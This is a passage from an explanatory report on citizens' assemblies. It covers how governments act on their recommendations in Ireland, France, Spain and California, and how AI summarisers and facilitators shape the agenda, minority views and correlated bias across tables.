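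The reply justifies showing people the process only if they can check what they see. Some participants wanted to compare the AI's summaries with the transcripts, which would catch altered words but not a skewed selection. To detect that, they would need to know how many people took part, how the software chose which participants to display, and how the group voted. A human editor who picks testimonies for an assembly's report can mislead readers in the same way, but all the readers get the same report and can argue about it. Software can easily give each person a different selection, so an organiser should show everyone the same chart. Two participants on opposite sides of the minimum wage question could have found out that something was wrong by comparing screens.

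## What governments do with the recommendations

An assembly's recommendations change nothing until someone with the power to act adopts them, however fair people think the assembly was. Most assemblies can only advise. The sponsor may publish a reply, adopt some of the advice, turn it into a bill, call a referendum or do nothing.

### From a report to a decision

The easiest response for a government is a written reply, because accepting a recommendation on paper doesn't oblige any ministry to carry it out. A ministry may also adopt only part of a proposal, often through rules it can change without a new law. If the government introduces a bill, parliament and anyone who lobbies it have a chance to rewrite the proposal. A referendum lets voters decide, but politicians still choose the wording.

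Ireland's Constitutional Convention dealt with ten topics between 2012 and 2014, and a Citizens' Assembly dealt with five more between 2016 and 2018. *What happens after a citizens' assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018), by the Convention's research director, David Farrell, reports some progress on eight of the Convention's ten topics by July 2018. The government had rejected the recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights, and those on women's participation in politics had produced no visible results.

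Official replies did not reliably predict what followed. The government never formally answered the Convention's 12 recommendations for reforming the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, yet the Dáil adopted most of them in June 2016. The government accepted the recommendation to lower the voting age and promised a referendum for 2015, but hadn't held one three years later.

Going by Farrell's tables and the Electoral Commission's list, six Irish referendums have followed recommendations from these bodies and their successors. Voters approved three.

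| Proposal | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | May 2015 | Passed |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents | May 2015 | Failed |
| Lift the constitutional ban on abortion | May 2018 | Passed |
| Remove the offence of blasphemy | October 2018 | Passed |
| Widen the definition of the family | March 2024 | Failed |
| Replace the clause on women in the home | March 2024 | Failed |

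On abortion, the assembly and the public agreed closely. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, reports that 64% of members favoured abortion without restriction and that 66% of voters then approved the amendment. The assembly had also produced a detailed legal framework, which a parliamentary committee largely endorsed, so voters knew what law would follow a yes vote.

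In 2024 the Irish government held a referendum on a weaker care clause than its citizens' assembly on gender equality had recommended. One of the assembly's 45 recommendations would have obliged the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community, and a parliamentary committee proposed similarly strong wording. Under the government's clause, the state would only "strive" to support care, and only within families. According to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 73.9% voted against that clause and 67.7% against a new definition of the family, on a turnout of 44.4%. Glennon warns against blaming the defeats on any one cause. But because the public never voted on the assembly's care proposal, the result is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted it.

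The abortion vote is also weaker evidence of influence than its fame suggests. Glennon thinks a public consensus for change already existed. A reader who commented under Farrell's article argued that the assemblies merely gave the government cover for referendums that junior coalition partners wanted anyway. A more moderate version is that politicians knew the law had to change but feared a backlash, and the assembly let them share the responsibility. If so, the assembly affected when politicians acted more than what they did.

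The Irish government has since become less enthusiastic about citizens' assemblies. The Journal reports that it has set up no new ones since the 2024 defeats, and that its 2025 programme mentions none. Politicians can strengthen a proposal as well as dilute it. The Irish Times' *Possession of all drugs for personal use should be decriminalised, committee recommends* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee on drugs went further than the drugs assembly by backing decriminalisation for all drugs. However, the government's lack of enthusiasm suggests that strengthening a proposal may not help.

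### Three honest counts of the same reply

Suppose an assembly on drugs makes ten recommendations, and the government treats them like this:

| What the government does | Recommendations | Of which it had already planned |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts as written | 2 | 1 |
| Adopts in a weaker form | 4 | 2 |
| Accepts in its reply, then does nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects | 3 | 0 |

A minister can truthfully announce that the government accepted seven of an assembly's ten recommendations. A campaigner who counts only those adopted intact gets two. A researcher who wants to know what the assembly changed excludes anything the government would have done anyway, and gets three.

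The French Citizens' Convention for Climate produced this kind of disagreement on a larger scale. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people chosen by lot drew up 149 measures for cutting emissions, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter" to parliament or a referendum. European Alternatives, a civil society organisation, counted only 15 that the government had effectively implemented by mid-2021. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* covers the government's bill and executive measures from the same period and counts proposals accepted in a modified form separately. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) examines the longer-term record. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) reports research that tried to establish what would have happened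 without the Convention.

| Count | Adopted in full | Adopted in modified form | Changed by the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Alternatives | about 10% | – | – |
| *The promises and disappointments* | 10% | 37% | – |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | – |
| Pfeffer | – | – | 33% |

The French government adopted either a tenth of the measures or nearly three-quarters, depending on the count. Part of the difference arises because some measures took effect years later, and most of the rest depends on how generously one counts modified proposals. For example, the Convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government reduced the limit to two and a half hours, which affected so few routes that the proposal could be counted as adopted with changes or as barely adopted.

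The European Climate Foundation commissioned the more favourable count, and the foundation's network for promoting climate assemblies, which Smith coordinates, published it. Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does (2023) warn in *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* that many researchers in this field are also advocates and that the literature favours success stories. The 71% could still be right, but this potential bias is a reason to check it against other methods.

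### What would have happened anyway

Pfeffer and colleagues examined 488 recommendations from climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the UK and Berlin. They compared each with government policy, using more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys, some with the officials who had written the policies. About two-thirds of the recommendations were more ambitious than existing policy, and only one was less ambitious.

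To judge influence, they used a method based on Bayesian reasoning, in which each piece of evidence changes the odds that the assembly made a difference:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the assembly mattered ÷ chance if it didn't)

Agreement between a recommendation and a later policy is weak evidence that the assembly made a difference, because the government may already have been planning the policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher starts with even odds that an assembly influenced a measure. An official then says that a recommendation settled a dispute between ministries, and the researcher considers such a remark four times as likely if the assembly mattered. The odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Later the researcher finds a draft of the same measure dated before the assembly first met. If such a draft is ten times as likely when the assembly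 made no difference, the odds fall to 4 to 10, or 29%.

The team found that 48 recommendations had influenced policy in France, two in Berlin, one in Austria and none in Germany, Scotland or the UK. Berlin's government, however, had reported that it took up 43 of 47 recommendations fully or in part. Much of what governments present as a response is existing policy, relabelled.

Recommendations that had an effect mostly added to existing plans or gave them momentum. Eight introduced ideas that policymakers hadn't been debating, and seven helped to break a political deadlock. One of those seven was the French measure on building over open land. Officials said it settled in their favour a dispute they had long been losing, and the resulting law requires France to halve the rate of such building and bring it to net zero by 2050. But no assembly in the six cases stopped a government plan or reversed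 a government's position.

These results depend on the judgement and memory of the people interviewed. A ministry that won an argument thanks to the Convention has reason to praise it, while officials elsewhere may be reluctant to admit that citizens changed their plans. For 13% of the recommendations, the evidence was too thin or contradictory for a verdict. The method also covers only specific policy decisions, so it misses any slower effect on public debate. Even so, such errors can't easily explain the wide gap between France and the rest.

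### Britain and France

Climate Assembly UK resembled the French Convention in many ways. Its organisers chose 108 members by lot and divided them into three groups of 36 to cover travel, the home, consumption, and food and land use, according to a 2020 account by the Carnegie Endowment. The members made more than 50 recommendations in a 556-page report. As far as Pfeffer's team could establish, none of the recommendations changed a policy decision, most often because they added little to what the government was already doing or planning.

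Parliament set up the British assembly without the backing of the government, which would have had to act on its report. Because its remit was broad, the assembly divided its members by topic. Pfeffer cites research by Elstub and colleagues which found that this made the results seem less representative to officials. A recommendation on home heating, for example, came from a third of an already small assembly.

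In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals and told his government to write a law based on them. The assembly's members had legal help to turn their ideas into usable text. Macron later rejected several measures, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and ministers weakened many others. But his promise had drawn the attention of journalists, campaigners and opposition parties, who noticed each retreat and made it more politically damaging. Pfeffer concludes that political leadership explains the French result better than the assembly's design does.

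That conclusion is tentative because only one of the six cases was a clear success. France had also just been through the yellow vest protests, which gave the president an urgent reason to act, and any one of these advantages might have mattered most. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) concludes that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence on policy, possibly because their recommendations are hard to incorporate into policymaking. WRI's *Citizens’ Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* reports more influence at the local level.

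Politicians might act more readily if an assembly's support made an unpopular policy more popular. Pfeffer and colleagues tested this in three American surveys and one German one, in which people read endorsements of a carbon tax from different sources. For a tax that would cost households around $50 a month, an endorsement from any source raised support. Endorsements from assemblies worked no better than those from governments or environmental groups. Scientists' endorsements worked best, so a minister who only wants political cover could get it from a panel of scientists, which would cost less than an assembly.

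### Which proposals survive

A government can accept the recommendations it already liked and ignore the rest, which critics call cherry-picking. Font, Smith and colleagues (*Cherry-picking participation*, 2017) looked for this in 571 proposals from 39 local participation exercises in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. They checked documents and interviewed officials, politicians and participants to find out what had happened to each proposal at least three years later. Authorities had fully carried out about a third of the proposals, carried out another third partly or in altered form, and dropped the rest.

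The researchers then estimated how each factor affected a proposal's chance of full implementation when the others stayed the same:

| Factor | If true | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and civil servants both fully support it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones, while outside funding cut the chance of rejection by 15 points. The town's size, wealth and experience of public participation made no clear difference.

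Support inside the authority had the strongest effect, but it's the hardest factor to measure afterwards, because officials who have built something like a cycle path may misremember how much they liked the idea at first. Most of the exercises were open to anyone and many of the proposals were small, so we can't assume that a national assembly on assisted dying or climate change would have the same high success rate. The preference for cheap and familiar ideas is more likely to apply there too, because governments at every level have the same reasons for it.

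Proposals also fared better when organisers provided facilitators, good information and outside specialists. They had a 45% chance of full implementation and were almost 20 percentage points less likely to fail than proposals from exercises with none of these. Font and colleagues suggest that authorities willing to invest in a good process are also more willing to act on the results. If so, improving the process while the authority remains indifferent would raise a proposal's chances by much less than these differences.

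The content of a recommendation also affects how governments respond to it. The French government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and Averchenkova and colleagues found that it was more responsive to detailed proposals. A vague recommendation makes it easier for officials to claim that they are already doing what it asks.

Follow-up also influences whether governments act on recommendations. In participatory budgeting, the authority has usually set the money aside beforehand, and some residents can often oversee what it does next. Most assemblies disband after they report, and the minister who commissioned the report may leave office before anyone has to respond to it. In the Missions Publiques interview *Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Smith attributes part of the disappointment with climate assemblies to lost political memory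 and missing follow-up mechanisms.

Some researchers want to make assemblies a lasting part of government. This can mean formal steps, such as a law, a permanent budget or a duty to reply, which researchers call institutionalisation. Assemblies can also become embedded, meaning that officials and the public come to treat them as a normal way to make decisions. Formal steps may encourage this change but don't guarantee it. For example, a parliament legally required to debate a report can still give it only an hour. In Ireland, assemblies seemed to have become embedded through repeated use, but without a permanent body the government could simply stop holding them.

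In *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, Pfeffer and Newig advise designers to consider first how politicians will use an assembly, and to welcome some of this strategic use. An assembly that helps one ministry defeat another, as in France, may achieve more than one that stays out of politics, but its members may not have agreed to be used that way.

### Engaged California

The best-documented government exercise to combine online deliberation with AI synthesis followed the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. California's Office of Data and Innovation had built a platform called Engaged California and planned to make social media rules for young people its first topic. According to democracy.community, the state changed the topic to the fires only weeks before the launch.

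The process took about six months. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* describes the main steps:

1. People affected by the fires wrote 1,289 comments about their concerns and ideas for recovery.
2. Specialists in policy and disaster relief, together with community leaders, used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options.
3. Participants discussed the options online and cast 3,977 votes on them.
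4. The state published the five most popular options as an action plan.

Marino and Weinberg report in *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* that California invited more than 3,000 people and over 900 took part. This was a consultation rather than a mini-public, because the state did not select participants by lottery. Each option received about 209 votes on average, so the final ranking reflects the opinions of a few hundred people at most.

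Residents' average support for the five priorities ranged from 82% for a guide to financial help and for special teams to speed up building permits, to 92% for burying power lines. The other two were better water systems for firefighting and more robust emergency communications. Few people would oppose any of these before knowing the cost. The option on power lines called for burying them "whenever possible", which doesn't specify how much to spend or which streets come first.

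Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, similarly describes short written exchanges of this kind as generally insufficient for settling complex trade-offs. The later article with Marino, however, states in the Miami Herald's version that participants did make trade-offs. They certainly ranked their priorities, but ranking popular options is easier than deciding what to give up for them.

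In *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the California Office of Data and Innovation promised only that the priorities would "inform and guide" officials. The state's website now lists what officials have done under each heading. Marino and Weinberg, who are close to the programme, write that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions".

The list is long, but it has the same weakness as Berlin's 43 out of 47. One of its main items on power lines is an order that Governor Newsom signed in March 2025, the month the platform opened and well before the final vote. The county's review of its emergency alerts followed confusion during the fires. Permit centres had helped more than 12,000 people, though the list doesn't show whether residents' votes influenced decisions to open or expand them. Residents had also asked for a comprehensive catalogue of financial support. The reply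 describes relief funds, mortgage help and plans to guide families through the system, but it doesn't describe a catalogue.

Some of these actions may well have happened faster because residents backed them. Officials could support that claim by publishing what they had planned before the first comment arrived and what they changed afterwards. Without that baseline, the list shows only that the government and residents wanted many of the same things.

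The exercise did some things well. Moderators had to deal with fewer than 5% of posts, mostly spam, although many participants had recently lost their homes. The state also reported back in detail, which many sponsors never do. It has since invited more than 247,000 state employees to discuss making government more efficient. The state is more likely to act on recommendations on this subject, because it can change its own procedures without a power company's cooperation.

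Britain's water consultation, which used AI to sort responses, had a more dramatic outcome, the decision to abolish the regulator. But the quick sorting only made the responses easier to use, and doesn't show whether they changed the conclusion.

An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026 is a useful comparison because its subject was AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use the technology. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations after more than 1,000 hours of combined work. County officials joined the organisers and members at a public discussion of the results in November. It's too early to judge how many the county will adopt, but the conditions are favourable because the county raised the question itself and rules for its own staff cost little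 to introduce. If it adopts few of them, cost is unlikely to be the reason.

### Does AI synthesis keep minority views at scale?

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that AI can organise thousands of contributions into a map of themes while preserving minority positions that would otherwise be lost. This would let assemblies and consultations work at national scale. Weinberg cites as examples Engaged California and Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

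The claim about scale is sound for processing text, but these examples don't need AI quite as much as Weinberg suggests. At two minutes each, one person could read all 1,289 California comments in 43 hours. At three minutes each, the Fort Collins responses would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Coding them properly would take longer, which would be expensive for a small city but not impossible. AI's advantage is much clearer with 50,000 responses. Reading more contributions also doesn't make people deliberate more, since each participant may still only write a comment and cast some votes.

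The claim about minorities is weaker, and Weinberg's own article includes the counterargument that summarising tools tend to lose uncommon views. In its hypothetical example, 200 out of 10,000 people raise a transit plan's effect on an immigrant neighbourhood, and the software files their comments under "community impact". The tests on DeliberationBank support this concern, since every model represented people with minority views less well. Organisers can design a system to preserve minority positions, but they shouldn't assume that it will do so by default.

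Engaged California illustrates both possibilities. Its website shows the votes for and against each option, so anyone can see how many people disagreed. It shows no votes on concerns that never became one of the 19 options. Renters had asked officials not to forget them, and although none of the five priorities mentions renters, the official response does address their request. Either a person or the software evidently identified the request, but the website doesn't show which.

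Weinberg sensibly proposes that before a government uses a synthesis tool, independent evaluators should show that it protects rare and dissenting contributions at least as well as people do. A tool that failed would be disqualified. An organiser could run a simple version of this test by adding 20 known minority arguments to a trial set of comments, giving the set to the tool and to human analysts, and counting how many of those arguments remain after each stage. Until tools pass such tests, the claim that they protect minority views is unproven.

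### Faster reports and cheaper promises

Supporters of AI hope that faster, clearer reports will reach officials while they can still act on them. Speed will help where synthesis causes the delay. In Los Angeles, a plan had to arrive before the rebuilding to be useful, and six months was quick. But about two years passed between Ireland's drugs report and a parliamentary committee's conclusions on it, so producing the report three weeks sooner would have made no difference.

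AI may do more good by making recommendations specific. Members could use a model to find the relevant law, estimate costs and spot gaps in a proposal before they vote. They could also use it to check what the government is already doing. In Pfeffer's study, 43% of the reasons for a recommendation's lack of impact were that it added little to existing or planned policy. Members who knew this in advance could ask for something stronger or spend the time on another subject. Nobody has yet shown that such help increases uptake, and more ambitious proposals might meet more resistance.

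The opposite expectation is that cheap consultation will be easier to commission, reinterpret and ignore. An Irish assembly costs about €1.4 million, and a minister who spends that much has some reason to want a result. If a similar exercise cost a tenth as much, ministers could use it to postpone a decision or appear responsive. In Spain, authorities were more likely to act on well-resourced exercises, which fits this concern but doesn't show that the spending made them act. Ignoring people can still reduce trust in a government, as the Flemish experiment found, but only if the public hears about it.

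Officials can also find support for almost any policy among 10,000 comments, and an AI system can quickly write a reply that links each existing programme to something a resident said. Condensing the comments into a few clear priorities would limit officials' freedom to pick and choose, provided that participants control the final list.

| Why recommendations fail | What AI could do | What it leaves alone |
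|---|---|---|
| The report arrives too late | Speed up sorting and drafting | Delays in government and parliament |
| The wording is vague | Help members add legal and practical detail | Officials' power to weaken it |
| The government already plans to do it | Search existing policy before members vote | Plans the government hasn't published |
| It costs too much | Estimate costs and suggest cheaper versions | Who pays |
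| It conflicts with what ministers want | Very little | The conflict |
| Nobody follows it up | Track decisions and publish the results | Who can demand an answer |

The strongest predictors of uptake are support within the authority and commitment from its leaders, and AI has little effect on either. AI may be more useful for tracking what happens to recommendations. Weinberg suggests using it to compare recommendations with later decisions and publishing the results. Such a system would be good at finding policies that resemble recommendations, but Berlin's government relied on resemblance when it reported 43 successes where researchers found two. The comparison would be far more informative if the sponsor published its existing plans and budgets before the assembly met, because anyone could then exclude what was already planned, with or without AI.

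## Who controls the agenda when a model runs the process

Governments decide what happens to an assembly's recommendations, but they and the organisers have already influenced what members can recommend by choosing the question, themes, speakers and voting rules. A few people therefore hold most of the agenda-setting power before a model takes over any of this work.

### Who set the agenda in France and Ireland

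The French Citizens' Convention for Climate combined the work of its members and professionals. The prime minister's letter setting it up called this "co-construction" but gave no guidance on how to do it. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, describe what happened. They belonged to a group of 30 social scientists who observed the Convention, at least 20 at any one time.

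A governance committee had the most control. The prime minister named its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 others. Convention members took turns in two more seats. The committee divided the work into five themes: housing, work and production, transport, food, and consumption. These mostly concern how people use energy, so the Convention hardly discussed how France should generate it, including the role of nuclear power.

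The committee also chose most of the experts. It didn't always explain its choices or distinguish academics from advocates, and on several occasions nobody followed up on members' requests for particular speakers. Experts usually spoke in turn and had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. In the final session, the researchers asked 65 members which sources had mattered most in forming their opinions, and 92% named these outside experts.

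Members of the Convention learned the voting rules only hours before the final votes. They voted on 44 blocks of one to 13 measures, not on each measure separately. Suppose 90% of members want better trains and only 40% want higher motorway tolls. If one block contains both, members who care more about trains will vote for it, and the tolls will pass too. The Convention approved 43 of the 44 blocks, all but one of them with at least 85% support. Giraudet and colleagues think that block voting contributed to this high support, and that trust between the groups did too, since members had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures they approved.

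But members also defied the committee. It had planned a discussion of the carbon tax, which had helped set off the yellow vest protests. During the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists, arguing that they weren't there to make up for the government's failings on the tax. Nobody raised the subject again. Members later refused to put their technical proposals to a referendum, although prominent committee members had encouraged them to. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the committee strongly framed the work but left members responsible for the result.

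The carbon tax, however, is an awkward example of members' control. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members surveyed supported raising it, but a handful of people then ended the discussion without a vote. By the last session, 57% of the 105 who voted wanted a five-year moratorium before anyone discussed an increase, though the Convention had never returned to the arguments. Nuclear power is a harder test of members' control, because members can more easily object to a panel in front of them than notice a theme that nobody has proposed.

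In Ireland, the chair nominated by the Taoiseach holds many of these powers, as "the sole judge of proceedings". Ní Shúilleabháin, who chaired the 2022–23 assembly on biodiversity loss, writes in *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) that "a lot of power comes with the role". The chair oversees the programme, makes sure that the speakers and briefing materials are impartial, and drafts recommendations with the secretariat from summaries of members' discussions. She would also have had the casting vote in a tie. Apart from parliament's terms of reference, no formal document defines the role, so it varies with the person.

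Ní Shúilleabháin used some of that power to widen the agenda. She went to the country's largest agricultural show to invite farming groups, and all the national farming associations addressed the members. A session on whether nature should have legal rights took place only because members asked for it. This is her own account, and a chair who had ignored members would be less likely to publish one. Still, members knew who was in charge, and she walked between the tables so that they could talk to her.

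### The control points a model adds

An AI facilitator or summariser has settings that do some of the same work as a chair's decisions, and members may not know that these settings exist. Suppose a council holds an assembly on whether to open a drug consumption room. It hires a vendor, whose discussion platform runs on a language model trained by another company, the developer. Control would typically be divided like this:

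| Setting | Who can set it | Who can see it | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Vendor, perhaps with the organisers | Vendor, and others if it is published | Sponsor through the contract, members if they have read it |
| Model and version | Vendor picks the model, developer trains and updates it | Only the developer knows how it was trained | Sponsor can demand another model, members can refuse to use it |
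| Evidence the model can search | Organisers and their experts | Members, if organisers publish the list | Members, by asking for additions |
| Candidate texts and their ranking | Vendor's software | Members usually see only the winners | Members can reject a text they see but can't miss one they don't |
| Threshold for intervening | Vendor | Vendor | Almost nobody in the room |

A system prompt can contain a decision that looks like a technical detail. "Help members agree a workable plan for the room" assumes that the room will open, while "Help members decide whether to open a room" leaves that decision to them. Members shown both prompts would immediately notice the difference.

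The model itself is harder to inspect. A vendor can compare models but usually doesn't know how the developer trained them. The developer may also replace a version during an assembly that lasts months. The facilitator could then behave differently at the last meeting than at the first, even though neither the council nor the vendor has changed its instructions.

Leaving out one candidate statement can change which of the others wins. Ranking rules have a similar effect on platforms where people read each other's comments. *AI in Deliberative Democracy* (Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere, 2025) reviews 27 online platforms that public institutions use to consult citizens. Several move the most popular comments up the list, while Make.org, a French civic platform, moves up the most positive ones. Under a rule like Make.org's, "A room near the hospital would save lives" could appear above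 "This site would endanger people at the recovery hostel" even if more people agreed with the warning.

The threshold for intervening determines how often a model speaks. In the hiring experiment, the AI facilitator intervened only when it scored a possible intervention above 70 out of 100. A vendor could set a higher threshold for raising objections than for prompting quiet members, and groups would hear fewer objections without knowing why.

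### A chatbot that knows what the experts told it

Researchers at the University of Wuppertal in Germany have tried giving members a model as a source of information. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a mini-public on how to encourage democratic participation, held in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was the first mini-public in Germany to offer its members an AI system designed for that use. The researchers filled a database with the information experts had given the members, who could question a chatbot about it whenever they liked.

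According to the University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025), not everyone dares to ask a question in front of an audience, and the way experts present their knowledge can affect members' attitudes. The chatbot lets people ask in private and answers in simple language. The researchers intended it as an additional aid, not a replacement for anyone. They planned to build a new database for each assembly and run it on the university's own servers. The project was publicly funded, so it depended less on a commercial vendor than most such tools would.

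Limiting the database to the experts' material makes the model less likely to introduce unvetted claims, but it also means that whoever chooses the experts largely decides what the chatbot can answer. A chatbot built this way for the French Convention would have had little to offer on nuclear power. If a member had asked about it, a good system would have replied that its documents didn't cover the question, while a poor one would have answered from the model's training data, with no expert responsible for the answer. The University of Wuppertal's *Artificial intelligence and citizens' councils* lists distorted knowledge and influence on users among the problems the project set out to study.

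Asking a chatbot in private also loses some of the scrutiny that comes with questioning an expert in front of everyone, when the whole assembly hears the answer and another expert can dispute it. Organisers could partly make up for this by showing all members an anonymous list of the questions put to the chatbot. The questions it couldn't answer would be a good indication of which experts were missing.

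Blank surveyed members before, during and after the process, and observed and interviewed them, to find out how the chatbot affected their deliberation. To measure the chatbot's power to set the agenda, researchers would have to vary its database. They could have all members hear the same experts, give a randomly chosen half access to a version of the chatbot with extra documents, and see whether the two halves made different proposals.

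### What the platforms disclose

Most organisers will buy a platform instead of building one, so it matters what vendors let them check. Östling and colleagues asked the organisations behind the 27 platforms. Only 12 replied, and only six of those used AI. Four said they had ways to make their AI auditable and explainable, but they meant different things:

- Ask Parliament uses a publicly available language tool and publishes its own code.
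- Your Priorities has published a scientific article on how its system works.
- Go Vocal links each summary to the original comments but gives no information about the code behind it.
- LiquidFeedback has a policy of avoiding "black box-like behaviour", though it did not share the policy.

Go Vocal's links help readers, but an auditor who wants to know why the software merged two themes needs more. Three platforms were neutral on whether AI made deliberation more transparent and accountable to the public, and one tended to disagree. Go Vocal thought AI summaries that combine several people's views into new statements would probably reduce accountability.

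About half of the 27 platforms used or planned to use open-source software, whose code anyone can read. However, an open-source platform can still rely on a closed model. Your Priorities is open source, but its assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training the public can't inspect. A council could therefore read all of the platform's code without learning why the assistant summarised a debate as it did.

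The figures are small, come from the platforms themselves and probably understate how many of them use AI now. They are still a warning to sponsors, because "auditable" in a vendor's brochure could mean any of the four things listed.

### The same bias at every table

Developers including Make.org hope that AI facilitators will run many small groups at once. According to Democracy Technologies, Stanford has held a deliberation with more than 11,000 participants, or about 1,100 groups of ten, though with a fairly passive AI moderator. At that scale, a bias shared by the facilitators would matter a great deal.

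Suppose each table's facilitator shifts support for a proposal by some number of percentage points, up or down. Before anyone has tested the facilitators, these biases are equally likely to go either way, with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between the biases at any two tables is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With k tables of equal size, the bias in the overall result has a standard deviation of:

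s × √(r + (1 − r) / k)

When organisers add tables, the second term shrinks because unrelated biases cancel out, but the first term, r, stays the same. The table below sets s at 5 points. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured s or r for human or AI facilitators in an assembly.

| Correlation between tables | Typical bias with 20 tables | Typical bias with 1,250 tables |
|---|---|---|
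| 0 | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points |

Suppose a proposal would get 47% of the vote without any bias. If the biases follow a bell curve, 20 facilitators with unrelated biases would push it over 50% in about one in 250 assemblies. With a correlation of 0.5, that would happen in about one in five, and with identical biases, in more than one in four. Going from 20 tables to 1,250 would make an assembly far more impressive to the public but would hardly reduce a bias that the tables share.

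However, human facilitators don't have a correlation of 0. In Ireland, a single firm supplied them all, and people with the same training and instructions will share some habits. Copies of one model wouldn't have a correlation of exactly 1 either, since they respond to different conversations. A single model could also have a smaller bias to begin with. Suppose human facilitators have a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 tables, a model with the same bias at every table would do no worse than the human facilitators if its standard deviation were 1.9 points or less.

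A shared bias is also easier to find and correct. An auditor can give a model the same recorded discussion a thousand times, swap the two sides' arguments and see whether its questions or summaries change. The same test wouldn't work on human facilitators, because they would remember the first run. If the audit finds a 5-point bias and new instructions reduce it to 1 point, every table benefits, and the result is about as good as with 20 unrelated human facilitators.

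This is a good argument for a model only if somebody has actually audited it, not just if an audit is possible. A sponsor could also abuse the same power. Tilting a human-run assembly would mean briefing 20 facilitators, any of whom might tell a journalist, while tilting an AI-run one could take a single edit to the system prompt.

### How much to hand over, and to whom

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the case for large-scale AI facilitation. They argue that a model can prompt people to reflect, sort what they write and keep the discussion civil, at little cost per additional participant. They set four principles: AI should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and support active citizenship without replacing it. They would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions.

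Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish between AI that discovers agreement and AI that generates it. The first kind finds statements by participants that people on different sides already support, while the second writes a new consensus text, as the Habermas Machine does. Discovery is safer in one respect, since participants wrote every word. But the software still selects which statements to display, and a rule that rewards broad support will hide a good idea that only a minority has understood so far.

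Enríquez and colleagues list the concentration of power in those who control AI as a risk, but reply that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention. That is a reasonable description of online debate, where social media companies already run the discussion. It doesn't fit a citizens' assembly of 100 people, which can hire human facilitators. Enríquez and colleagues themselves accept that good structure without AI can work on a modest scale.

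Many practitioners want to limit AI to supporting tasks, but they disagree about which tasks those are. DemocracyNext warns that too much automation could erode the "productive friction" that makes assemblies valuable. LiquidFeedback doesn't use AI to moderate because it thinks this would undermine users' trust. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, would instead limit AI to facilitation. In 2024, Taiwan texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertising, then chose 447 people to deliberate at tables of ten. Under a rule Tang describes as "AI only facilitates", members had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go any further.

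Taiwan's rule limits what a model can promote, because no idea leaves a table without people's support. It gives less protection against a model keeping ideas out, for example by moving on before a hesitant member has finished making a case. A task described as "support" can therefore still give a model some control over the agenda.

Other critics object to private control over the model, whatever task it does. Enríquez and colleagues cite Allen and Weyl as an example of the view that algorithmic systems inevitably carry their creators' values and so replace self-government with rule by technicians. Tang took a similar message from a consultation of Americans that had OpenAI as a partner, saying that nobody wants one company opaquely "adjusting a monoculture for everyone". The report on the consultation wasn't finished when Tang said this. The concern is greatest when the developer has a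 stake in the answer. An assembly on regulating AI could easily use a model from a company that its recommendations would bind. Even if the company did nothing improper, people on the losing side would have a plausible reason to reject the result.

The Carnegie Endowment recommends developing public, open-source platforms to reduce dependence on vendors. Public ownership would deal with the commercial conflict of interest but could create another, because the government usually sponsors the process too. A ministry that wrote the remit and also ran the facilitator would have more control than either a ministry or a company has when they split those jobs. A university or an independent public body would be a better operator, as long as the sponsor couldn't change its instructions.

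Some researchers would use AI to take agenda-setting power away from sponsors. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) describes the ideas behind Democratic Commons, a project involving more than 30 researchers and practitioners from Make.org. One idea is an AI system that lets the public help set an assembly's agenda. Another is to identify, before a presidential election, the ten priorities that citizens most agree on. Tang has also proposed using Polis to set agendas online before people meet in person.

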